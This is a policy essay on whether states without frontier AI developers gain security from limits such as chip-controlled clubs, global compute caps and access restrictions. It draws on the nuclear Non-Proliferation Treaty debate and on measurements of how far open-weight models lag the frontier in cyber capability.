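# Do states without frontier AI gain security when frontier AI is limited to a few developers?

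## Which states, which limits, and what counts as a gain in security

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on enormous quantities of text, code and images, and a single model can then write software, explain a scientific paper or search a computer network for weaknesses. Few organisations can build one, because training takes thousands of specialised chips and can run for months. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that international rules could concentrate on five to ten very large companies. Most of the leading models come from the United States and China.

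A model that finds weaknesses for a defender also finds them for an attacker. For that reason, among others, researchers and officials have proposed limits on who may build or use frontier AI. Most states have no frontier developer, so the benefit a limit offers them is protection from other people's AI. Defenders of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly claim that it protects states without nuclear weapons by keeping their neighbours from getting them. To test the claim for AI, we first need to specify which states it concerns and which limits it refers to, because "limiting frontier AI" covers several policies that treat those states quite differently.

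### States that host no frontier developer

A non-frontier state is a state that hosts no frontier developer, whatever its size or wealth. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same test to select its sample. A jurisdiction passes if, on published outside estimates, no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026. An operation (or FLOP) is one elementary calculation, and the 10²⁶ figure comes from a 2025 California law. Jurisdictions in the sample also need some weight as markets or rule-makers, which a non-frontier state need not have. The sample consists of nineteen jurisdictions, ranging from Kenya to France, and the European Union. Each must govern models built elsewhere by companies it cannot license or tax.

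The United Kingdom is the hard case for a test based on headquarters. DeepMind's founders set it up in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and in December 2025 Fortune (2025) still gave London as its headquarters. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, calls it the most influential British AI company. Read literally, the test might make the UK a host. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, takes the other view because Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns DeepMind and DeepMind's most capable models are American products. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* supports this view, since the other party is Google LLC of California.

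Ownership is a better guide than location to which government can order a developer to stop, sell or withhold, and that power is what matters for security. A holder is a state that hosts frontier developers and can direct or restrict them. The UK is a non-frontier state, though an unusually well-connected one. In June 2026 the Trump administration moved to bar all non-Americans from Anthropic's latest models, according to the Hindustan Times' *What Britain needs to do to grasp its big opportunities in AI*, and *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that the withdrawal that month reached British users like everyone else. It is doubtful that London could do the same to Americans with Google's models, though having a large laboratory on British soil probably gives ministers a little leverage that Kenya lacks. Britain's hardware does not make it a holder either. Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer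 that anchors the country's public AI capacity, draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws some 25 to 35 times as much.

France clearly has its own AI developer but falls short on training compute. The French company Mistral trains and releases general-purpose models that the Hindustan Times calls the most advanced in continental Europe, but Schwab and colleagues put its estimated training compute below the 10²⁶ threshold and treat France as a boundary case. One larger training run could lift Mistral over that threshold, but the leading models keep improving, and Belfield notes that regulators intend such thresholds to rise over time so that they catch only a few systems. If "frontier" means the most capable models at a given time, France stays a non-frontier state until a French model comes near the best. In the meantime, it can fall back on Mistral's models if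 foreign ones become unavailable.

South Korea also hosts no frontier developer by the same count, but it has already legislated for one. Under a decree of January 2026, the most demanding rules apply only to models that meet all three of its conditions, one of which is 10²⁶ operations. Belfield lists Korea with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan as home to the companies behind advanced AI chips. Because the holders need what these companies supply, Korea can bargain over the terms of a limit.

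The United Arab Emirates is at the other end of the same supply chain. It imports advanced chips in large numbers but makes none. Having these chips in the country does not make it a holder, because new generations replace old ones within years or even months, and whoever controls the next shipment can keep the buyer behind.

### Club limits, ceilings and access restrictions

A club limit restricts frontier AI development to a few developers. The nonproliferation chapter of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences naming the chips and the recipient, inspectors would check that the chips are at their licensed locations, and firmware could disable a chip moved to an unauthorised country. Developers would guard their model weights, the trained parameters that anyone with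 enough hardware can run, and states would agree to ban the publication of models with the skill of an expert virologist.

The chapter aims these measures at "rogue actors", especially terrorists, and not at small states as such. It does not try to keep secrets from a rival superpower, on the grounds that security that strong would take years and cripple the developers. In practice, the great powers would keep frontier AI, and everyone else would depend on a licensing office to judge them legitimate customers.

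Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is more explicit about states. A state could import state-of-the-art chips in quantity only after assessors had found that it complied with the safeguards of a new international AI agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants. The chip-producing states could run the scheme more or less by themselves. A state that came into compliance could buy again, but Belfield expects frontier training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, which would keep most compliant states from training frontier models anyway. Developers in the supplier states would face safety rules, and perhaps a veto on very risky runs, but no fixed cap. Belfield grants that critics may attack the agreement, as they attack the nuclear treaty, for dividing states unfairly into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. Belfield names the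 Emirates and Saudi Arabia as importers that could resent the restrictions.

A ceiling binds every developer, including the leaders. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft of one, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed version. The 2025 agreement would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. Its cap is one hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. It is also lower than the paper's estimate of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, which is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The agreement would restrict some AI research as well, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability about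 threefold each year.

The same cap would apply to every state, but the United States and China would form the council that governs the agreement, with room to add others. States that stay out would face export controls, then sanctions, and as a last resort action to disrupt their projects. If agreed today, the cap would also favor a small group of developers from the start, because it stops new training but leaves current models in use. A company that had already trained a model above the cap would presumably keep it, while a latecomer could not lawfully train one as large.

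Finke (2026) adopts this kind of cap in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and asks when it should end. In Finke's scenario, China and the members of NATO sign, while some states with real but much smaller capability do not. Britain and France would be parties. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates would start outside, though Finke expects signatories to press the rest to join. The agreement would run for five years, but a party could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke has in mind an outsider acquiring enough chips to catch up with the leaders. A non-frontier state that relies on the cap could therefore lose its protection within half a year of a third country buying chips.

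An access restriction governs who may use a finished model. The company or its government can impose or lift one quickly, without a treaty. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) describes temporary American limits on two new models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the White House seems to have imposed on its own authority. In September 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, published a letter saying Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to a later model, Mythos 5.1. By October, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the institute was again testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though the minister did not list every model. Such a restriction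 burdens only users. The developer continues training, its home government loses nothing, and friendly foreign users can be shut out along with hostile ones.

Proposals combine these kinds of limits. *Superintelligence Strategy* combines chip controls with identity checks on customers, and Scher and colleagues combine their ceiling with a chip embargo against states that refuse to join.

### A gain against a baseline

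A limit makes a state more secure only in comparison with something, and the fair comparison is the same world at the same date without the limit. Last year is the wrong yardstick. AI may make everyone less safe for a while, and a limit that slows this down is still a gain. The sum for a non-frontier state then has three parts:

gain = harm from neighbours and other attackers that the limit prevents − harm from holders that it adds − defence and income that it costs

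"Other attackers" includes criminals and terrorists as well as states. Harm from holders may come from pressure, a cut-off of access or an accident, and the sum includes only the harm that the limit adds. The last term is included because a state that cannot buy a model cannot use it to repair its hospitals' software or help its companies earn more.

An example with invented numbers shows how the terms offset each other. State A fears its neighbour B and buys its AI from a distant holder, C. A new attack capability appears at the frontier and matters for 12 months, until defences catch up. If B had it throughout, A would suffer 10 units of harm, or about 0.83 a month. A limit that delays B by 6 months prevents 5 units of that harm. But the limit also adds 2 units of harm from C, which now faces fewer competitors, and A loses 2 units in defence and income, so A ends up 1 unit better off. If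 the delay is only 3 months, the limit prevents 2.5 units of harm but A still loses 4, leaving it 1.5 units worse off than with no limit. A breaks even at a delay of 4.8 months, when the harm prevented reaches 4 units.

The answer depends on factors that advocates on both sides tend to leave out. One of these, the timing of the harm, favours limits. The example spreads the harm evenly over the year, but an attack probably does most damage when it is new. If the monthly harm starts high and falls in a straight line to zero over the same 12 months, a 3-month delay avoids the three worst months and saves almost 4.4 units, so A gains instead of losing. The break-even delay drops to about 2.7 months.

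But only the delay that the limit adds can count as a gain. Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones with no agreement in force. If B trailed by seven months anyway, it would have the capability for only the last five months of the window, so even the strictest limit could save A no more than about 4.2 units. That barely exceeds the 4 units of cost, so a treaty would hardly be worthwhile.

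The 12-month window may also lengthen. *Superintelligence Strategy* concedes that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution and defends it as a way to gain time to strengthen society's defences. But if the limit also keeps good models from A's own defenders, the extra time helps A less. Suppose A's defences take 15 months instead of 12, and the 2 units of cost now cover only lost income. B, delayed by 6 months, then has the capability for 9 months and does 7.5 units of harm. The limit has prevented 2.5 units of harm, but A is again 1.5 units worse off.

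Each kind of limit affects the calculation differently. A club limit mainly delays B, and it leaves C stronger. A ceiling also restrains C, so the 2 units of harm from C might fall to zero, which would lower break-even to 2.4 months if A's other losses stayed the same. They might not, because A would also go without the better models that nobody was allowed to train. The effect of an access restriction depends largely on where B gets its AI. If B uses C's models, the restriction can deny them to B, but A will probably lose them under the same order. If B trains its own models or downloads one that someone else has published, the restriction prevents no harm from B but still harms A.

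## The nuclear argument that states without the bomb gain most

Diplomats and scholars have argued since the 1950s that limits on nuclear weapons do most for the states that never get them. In this setting a holder is a state with the bomb. The argument has four premises:

1. A state without the bomb has more to fear from a neighbour's bomb than from distant arsenals that already exist.
2. The limit does keep the bomb from neighbours.
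3. The holders do not exploit their monopoly more than neighbours would have exploited bombs of their own.
4. What the state gives up is small, or others compensate it.

If all four premises hold, the state is safer with the limit than without it. The danger from neighbours and how well the limit stops them determine the harm prevented, the holders' conduct determines the harm added, and the last premise determines the cost. Because the state's net gain is the harm prevented minus the harm added and the cost, the argument can still hold if one premise is weak. A state beside a dangerous neighbour could still gain even if the holders occasionally bullied it and paid it nothing.

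### Ireland's resolution and the bargain of 1968

Ireland, a small neutral state with no nuclear ally, was the first country to press at the United Nations for a limit on the spread of nuclear weapons. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, raised the matter in the General Assembly every year from 1958 until December 1961, when the Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 1665. The resolution called for an agreement under which states with nuclear weapons would not hand over control of them, or the information needed to make them, and other states would not make or acquire them.

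The premise about neighbours doesn't fit Ireland well. Britain, its nearest neighbour, had tested a bomb in 1952, and nobody expected a treaty to take it away. Aiken worried that each new nuclear state made a war more likely, and that a neutral country could not count on escaping it. The treaty's negotiators shared that worry. According to NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), a set of lecture notes, they were trying to prevent accidental nuclear wars and "catalytic" ones, in which a smaller state's bomb draws the great powers into the fighting.

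Officials at the time expected the bomb to spread quickly. John F. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, writes in Asterisk that Kennedy was drawing on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The study named eight states that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. McNamara thought many more could follow as the cost fell by a factor of two to five.

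The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. It sorts states by a date. Those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states, and everyone else joins as a state without the bomb. The two groups then exchange promises:

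- Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer the weapons to anyone and not to help a state without them to make them.
- Under Article II, the other parties promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their civil programmes.
- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and parties undertake to share equipment and knowledge for it.
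- Under Article VI, every party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. There is no deadline.
- Under Article X, a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The same article left the treaty's lifespan to a conference after 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

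A chapter of *Fighting Proliferation* points out that nobody had settled what the treaty counts as "assistance" or "manufacture", and that the treaty does not forbid one state without the bomb from helping another to get it. Article IV has caused more trouble. Most foreign ministries, including Tehran's and Washington's, take it to mean that states have a right to enrich uranium for civilian use, and a state that does so can then leave the treaty under Article X. If they are right about Article IV, Sokolski writes in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty's Untapped Potential to Prevent Proliferation*, it is hard to see why the treaty deserves much support as a barrier to the bomb.

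France objected to the treaty's whole design. Dombey, in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, quotes a note from the French embassy in Washington complaining that the draft treaty "sanctions the supremacy of some countries" over the rest. France already had the bomb and would have been one of the favoured countries, so its complaint is harder to attribute to envy. It did not join the treaty until 1992.

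### Joseph Nye's defence of unequal possession

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who ran non-proliferation policy in the Carter administration, defended the arrangement in "NPT: The Logic of Inequality", a 1985 article in Foreign Policy. He returned to the question in a 2005 column in the Taipei Times.

Nye thinks the best world would be one in which nobody had invented the bomb. Now that it exists, he argues, if everyone agreed to disarm, the states that cheated successfully would probably be closed and authoritarian. He therefore sees the choice as one between a few nuclear states and more of them. He thinks an impartial person could accept a few if they kept their weapons for self-defence, took special steps to make their use less likely and cut their arsenals as politics allowed. They would also have to use the weapons to help preserve the independence of all states, and never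 to build empires. In 2005 he judged that the treaty came close to meeting these conditions.

Nye's argument rests on security as well as ethics. He writes that most states join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they think they would be less secure if more states had the bomb. Inspections ease the fear that a neighbour is cheating, and American guarantees removed one reason for allies to build their own weapons. A government that accepts the risks of having a bomb also puts other people's lives at risk. One weapons programme tends to prompt another, as happened with China, India and Pakistan. More arsenals also mean more chances of an accident and more places for terrorists to steal from. Nye concludes that third parties are entitled to refuse a risk they did not choose.

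This argument covers the danger from neighbours well but the danger from nuclear-armed states less fully. Nye's conditions describe how those states ought to behave, but a government deciding whether to sign needs to know how they will behave for decades. In an earlier article, *Maintaining a nonproliferation regime*, Nye warned readers that he had been responsible for much of the policy under discussion and that this might affect his objectivity.

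### Is a neighbour's bomb the greater danger?

The American theorist Kenneth Waltz disagreed with this argument in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He argued that leaders gamble on conventional wars because the loser usually survives. Against a nuclear-armed opponent, they would be risking their own cities for gains that could hardly be worth it. A decent chance of retaliation would be enough to deter them.

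Waltz thought small arsenals could deter attack. A poor state might deploy ten real warheads and ten dummies and let others guess that it had more. To disarm it, an attacker would have to be certain where every real warhead was. He saw no reason why other hostile neighbours with nuclear weapons should behave worse than the Soviet Union and China, which shared a long border and dealt with each other cautiously. He also thought deterrence didn't require rulers to be especially rational, only to dislike catastrophic risks. Even Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya had backed off when their own rule was in danger.

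Most of this describes two neighbours that both have the bomb, so it is an argument for getting one, which is a different alternative to the treaty. The premise is about a state without the bomb whose neighbour has it, and for that state Waltz has a separate and weaker argument. He thinks nuclear blackmail works best when only one country has the weapons, or when the blackmailer has already lost soldiers in the war at issue. His examples are Harry Truman's pressure on Soviet troops to leave Azerbaijan in 1946 and Dwight Eisenhower's threats over Korea in 1953, and he says only that these may have worked. Once several countries have nuclear weapons, a state that threatens or strikes a neighbour without them cannot predict what the other nuclear powers will do.

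In this argument, a state without the bomb is safe because an outside nuclear power might step in. West Germany could believe that, but India sought an international guarantee in the 1960s and did not get one.

Waltz's own account of why states build the bomb also weakens his argument here. He writes that a country without nuclear allies wants the weapon all the more if an adversary has it, and he correctly expected Pakistan to follow India. India had reacted the same way to China. China beat India in a border war in 1962, and its first nuclear test, in October 1964, led Indians to debate openly for the first time whether to build a bomb, according to a history from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. These reactions are good evidence that governments fear a neighbour's bomb, but weaker evidence that the fear is justified, since no state has used a nuclear weapon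 in war since 1945.

The critics' best replies concern how a region gets to Waltz's stable world. Nye's *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* describes a "valley of vulnerability", in which a state close to the bomb invites attack before it can deter one. Waltz had already argued that such attacks achieve little, because the victim can start again. He thought that Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor had only made Arab governments more determined. Later events count against this argument. Israel also struck a Syrian reactor in 2007, and neither Iraq nor Syria has a bomb.

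Waltz accepts that a deterrent is dangerous if its owner has to fire early on what may be a false alarm. After India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Mian (1998) wrote in *The Politics of South Asia's Nuclear Crisis* that a missile could travel between their big cities in three to five minutes. Waltz would answer that a state with well-hidden warheads can wait before it responds. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose debate with Waltz was reviewed in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, doubted that states are under enough pressure to behave so sensibly, and expected deterrence between India and Pakistan to fail one day. Both sides can cite the two countries' 1999 war over Kargil, which broke out despite the bombs and stayed small, perhaps because of them.

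How much to fear a neighbour's bomb is therefore mostly a matter of judgement about a small chance of enormous harm. I expect most governments to side with Nye and Sagan, and their behaviour suggests they do. But whatever the probability of harm, the premise assumes that the dangerous state is a neighbour and the state allowed to keep the bomb is far away. India's neighbour China had the bomb, and the treaty recognised it as a nuclear state. Even if the treaty had worked perfectly, it could have protected India only from a Pakistani bomb.

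### Did the treaty keep the bomb from neighbours?

Nine states have nuclear weapons today. By Nye's count, there were eight when he first wrote on nuclear ethics four decades earlier. Pakistan and North Korea have since acquired them, and South Africa has given them up. Nine looks like a success compared with Kennedy's 15 to 25, and an article from the Council of American Ambassadors mainly credits the treaty, supported by American and Soviet protection of allies. *Strengthening Nonproliferation* (Wilson, 2018) describes an older ring of alliances that reduces demand for bombs and a later ring, built around the treaty, that restricts the supply of materials and technology. Wilson notes that most observers consider security fundamental.

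Four of the eight states on McNamara's list built the bomb: China, Israel, India and South Africa. None of them had a nuclear protector it trusted. The other four did not build it. Germany, Japan and Australia were American allies, while Sweden gave up the option without joining an alliance. In this small sample, protection predicts abstention fairly well. The treaty may also have mattered, because it let an ally see that its neighbours were abstaining too, but eight countries are too few to separate the two effects. Scheinman (2021) argues more generally that because so few states have built the bomb, scholars know much more about why states abstain than about why they build it.

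The success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is also hard to credit to its 1968 text, because a state that signed in 1970 was relying on enforcement that did not yet exist. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. Exporters tightened their controls after India's 1974 test, and inspectors gained stronger powers after they missed a secret Iraqi programme. Sanctions and air strikes backed up the rules, and most governments came to see the bomb as shameful or simply useless.

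Overall this is the best supported of the premises, even if the treaty is only partly responsible. But the premise was false in some regions, and the overall record is of little use to a state whose neighbour is an exception. North Korea used its treaty membership to disguise a weapons programme and then left. Pakistan never joined, and Indian officials held that China had helped it to build the bomb.

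### What the holders do with their advantage, and what they pay for it

India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. A few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the decision in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998), published in Foreign Affairs. He does not deny that a neighbour's bomb is frightening. His account of India's security covers China's attack in 1962 and its bomb in 1964, the war with Pakistan in 1965, and then Pakistan's own nuclear programme. He objects to the argument's premises about the states that have the bomb and about what other states give up by going without it.

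Singh argues that the five nuclear powers keep their weapons because the weapons work as a currency of power. If possession makes them safer, he asks, why would it be dangerous for India? He also accuses them of helping favoured clients acquire the technology without facing any consequences. Meanwhile, states without the bomb were asked to give up more. In 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent while the five were modernising their arsenals, and in 1996, after more than 2,000 tests, the five were ready to ban testing.

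His strongest argument is that India would not have been adequately compensated for giving up the bomb. He maps the states protected by some country's nuclear weapons. The map covers Europe and the former Soviet Union, the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia, but not Africa or southern Asia. Germany and Japan received protection in return for giving up the bomb, whereas India would have received nothing comparable, despite lying between a nuclear neighbour and one that would soon be nuclear.

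Other South Asians disputed that India was in danger. An article in Himal Southasian argued that the country was safer on the eve of the tests than ten years before, because relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* found that Indian leaders agreed the bomb was essential to security, but also that the public widely wanted recognition. Pakistan tested its own weapons within weeks, which is unlikely to have reassured India. Singh replies that Pakistan already had the bomb and that the tests only brought it into the open.

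Nye answers the charge of unfairness by arguing that unequal rules are not hypocritical if they rest on an impartial estimate of the risks. He adds that Article VI does not require prompt disarmament while undemocratic states cheat. The promise to disarm has not been empty, since Robichaud counts 57,000 American and Soviet warheads at the end of the Cold War, and the whole world had about 13,000 by 2023. But on Nye's reading, the nuclear states themselves judge when conditions are good enough for further cuts, and Singh has a point that this is an odd kind of obligation.

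Most states, though, gave up little by signing, whatever became of Article VI. Robichaud argues that there are few nuclear powers because nearly every government considered the bomb and decided against it. The evidence that most states did not want the bomb is decent, with a few exceptions such as India. Some signatories also gained reactors, through schemes such as the American Atoms for Peace programme. This does not show that the exchange was fair, but a state can gain from an unfair one.

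The premise about exploitation has the least evidence behind it. Scholars have studied how often nuclear threats succeed, but the premise compares them with threats that neighbours would have made with bombs they never built, which nobody can count. Nye (2022) traces nuclear threats from Nikita Khrushchev to Vladimir Putin, who has used them to keep the West from helping Ukraine, a country that gave up its Soviet warheads in return for assurances. Nye still holds that every country gains more in the long run from a strong non-proliferation regime than from its own arsenal. If Waltz is right that blackmail works best under a monopoly, then non-nuclear states owe some of their safety to rivalry among the nuclear states.

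Some scholars, including Matthew Kroenig, argue that great powers gain the most from non-proliferation, because a small state with a bomb is much harder to invade or push around. This casts doubt on the claim that states without the bomb gain most, though they could still benefit, since a treaty can help both sides. Part of what a great power gains, however, is the freedom to intervene against states like those it has persuaded to sign.

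### What an analogy can establish

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz concludes that critics who list the differences between the two technologies often miss how writers use the comparison. Writers use it to borrow a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, to identify failed policies to avoid, and to make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. None of these uses requires AI to resemble the bomb closely, but copying a nuclear institution or policy does.

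The conclusion is sensible, but the selection criteria favour it. Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so writers who think the comparison worthless were less likely to be included. Hatz also notes that all the works share a limit, because there has been only one nuclear history and nobody can rerun it without the treaty.

Some of the works reviewed criticize clubs of advanced states for creating an unfair division, as Belfield expected critics to do. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in the American lead, and agreement on non-proliferation came only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. So the nuclear limit depended on a balance between the states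 that had the bomb, and the states without it did not have to create that balance.

The nuclear argument can show what would have to be true for states without frontier AI to gain from limits on it, but not that they would gain. Each premise needs its own evidence about AI, and some of the conditions that helped the Non-Proliferation Treaty are missing. Anyone who obtains published model weights can copy them, which has no real nuclear parallel. Some states also border a holder of frontier AI, as Vietnam borders China and Mexico borders the United States. The argument that a distant holder is less dangerous than a neighbouring one is no more use to them than it was to India, which borders China.

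The starting point also differs, because nuclear arsenals already existed by 1968. A state that stayed out of the treaty would have faced them anyway, so the treaty added little to the harm the holders could do. Frontier AI is still improving quickly, and limiting it to a few developers would partly determine how far ahead they get, so the limit would be responsible for more of any harm they did. States without frontier AI would probably also give up more, since most governments that signed the nuclear treaty were renouncing a weapon they had little use for, while AI has uses in almost every part of an economy.

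## Diffusion: whether a limit keeps the capability from neighbours

The best-supported premise of the nuclear argument is that the treaty kept the bomb from most neighbours. Keeping frontier AI from neighbours is harder, because a neighbour can use a model without building one. It can wait until some developer publishes a model that is good enough, and download it. That wait is the diffusion lag, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its appearance in freely available models. For hacking skills, most 2026 measurements put the lag between four and seven months.

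### What a limit would have to control

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are scarce, the plants that produce them are large and hard to hide, and material used in one bomb is not available for another. Inspectors can weigh the material and check it against records. A frontier model needs chips, algorithms and months of training to produce its weights, and a rival can also learn from the answers the finished model gives its customers. Of these, an inspector could count only the chips.

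Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear supplier states control, while many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. By that measure, chips are easier to control than the equipment for making fissile material. But chips can be reused after a training run, and their owners can rent time on them to customers in other countries. Belfield also concedes that the scheme would be much less useful if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for huge concentrations of chips.

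Better algorithms are already improving models' capabilities. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that was much better at hacking than its June model, GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that both versions share one base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training that a developer gives a model after the main run. An inspector who watched only for new main runs would have missed this improvement.

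Trained weights are a computer file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, and the owner may never notice. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no developer had yet reached the third level of a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. A developer at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping a foreign intelligence service requires stronger security.

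Distillation copies a model's abilities without access to its weights. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and tasks, keeps the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model gains much of the stronger model's skill, and the developer doesn't have to repeat the trial and error that produced it. Customer accounts give the developer all the access it needs, and the traffic can look like ordinary use.

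American officials and researchers suspect Chinese companies of distilling American models, though nobody has publicly proved it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry thought GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of two American models, and that its developer, Z.ai, did not reply to a request for comment. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of training its Kimi K3 model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia chips covered by American export controls, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If both allegations are true, one company got around the limits on both chips and outputs.

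A September 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, which the Azerbaijani site Minval reprinted in Russian, compares nuclear weapons with frontier AI and concludes that nuclear history offers inspiration but no template. Governments built the bomb and still control it tightly, whereas private companies build frontier AI and move faster than regulators. The article also questions whether the nuclear rules achieved as much as their admirers think. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure and promises of protection, while Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. However, cost will stop very few governments from downloading a model that somebody else has paid to train.

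### A frontier that gets dearer and a capability that gets cheaper

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a reply to *Superintelligence Strategy*, that each new best model costs more to train than the last, but the cost of matching its abilities then drops quickly. She says it often takes only a couple of years for a task to move from a world-class computing cluster to a laptop with a good gaming chip. In August 2025, *Open-weight models*, a running series from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reported that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year or less.

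Toner thinks a policy has a much better chance of limiting who reaches the frontier than of limiting who reaches a fixed level of capability. Training the best model can take hundreds of thousands of chips, so export controls can realistically reduce the number of players who manage it. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, soon needs only a handful of chips. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land had enough in the soil. Inspectors would have to search more people every year and would catch a smaller share of them.

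A hostile government differs slightly from the terrorists Toner writes about, because it may want the best tools available, which Belfield's chokepoint could keep from it. But last year's tools are good enough to attack a state that runs its hospitals on old software. The weaker a state's defences, the more it has to fear from a fixed level of capability, which limits can hold back for only a short time.

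Toner proposes instead treating the lag as an adaptation buffer, a period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use it to prepare the operators of power and water systems, get new AI tools into widely used security software and plan for recovery after a large attack. They could also screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment to guard against engineered diseases. Toner accepts modest restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while, and she wants better tests so that preparation starts earlier. She does not promise that this will be enough, because a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, and infrastructure operators may be slow to change.

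In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose limits more strongly. They argue that non-proliferation is hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread, and that attempting it concentrates AI in a few companies and creates single points of failure. They would focus on resilience instead, including protection at the places where attacks arrive, such as email systems. This is sound advice for a state with enough engineers but less helpful to a poor one, and they don't show that a delay of a few months would be useless to a poor state.

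### How long the lag is

Epoch AI and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST), publish estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. They usually test an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did about as well, and count the months between the two releases. AISI published its results in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and The Straits Times reported NIST's figure for GLM-5.3 in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

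| Source | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | leading models | general | 3 months on average |
| AISI, internal tests | releases of January to September 2025 | cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | leading models since January 2026 | general | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | general | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | cyber | about 4 months |
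| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| NIST, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | cyber | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6 to 7 months |

NIST and Epoch AI differ by two or three months on the same model's lag, which is a fair guide to how precise such figures are. AISI's range is easier to explain, because the lag differed between its two kinds of test. Its testers made five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, from beginners' exercises to problems that usually need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did as well on these as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On simulated networks, where an attacker has to plan many steps, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also did not try hard to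 get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

Public tests can also be biased in the opposite direction. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap between open and closed models was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, possibly because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. However, according to the same analysis, private testers often reach open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the original.

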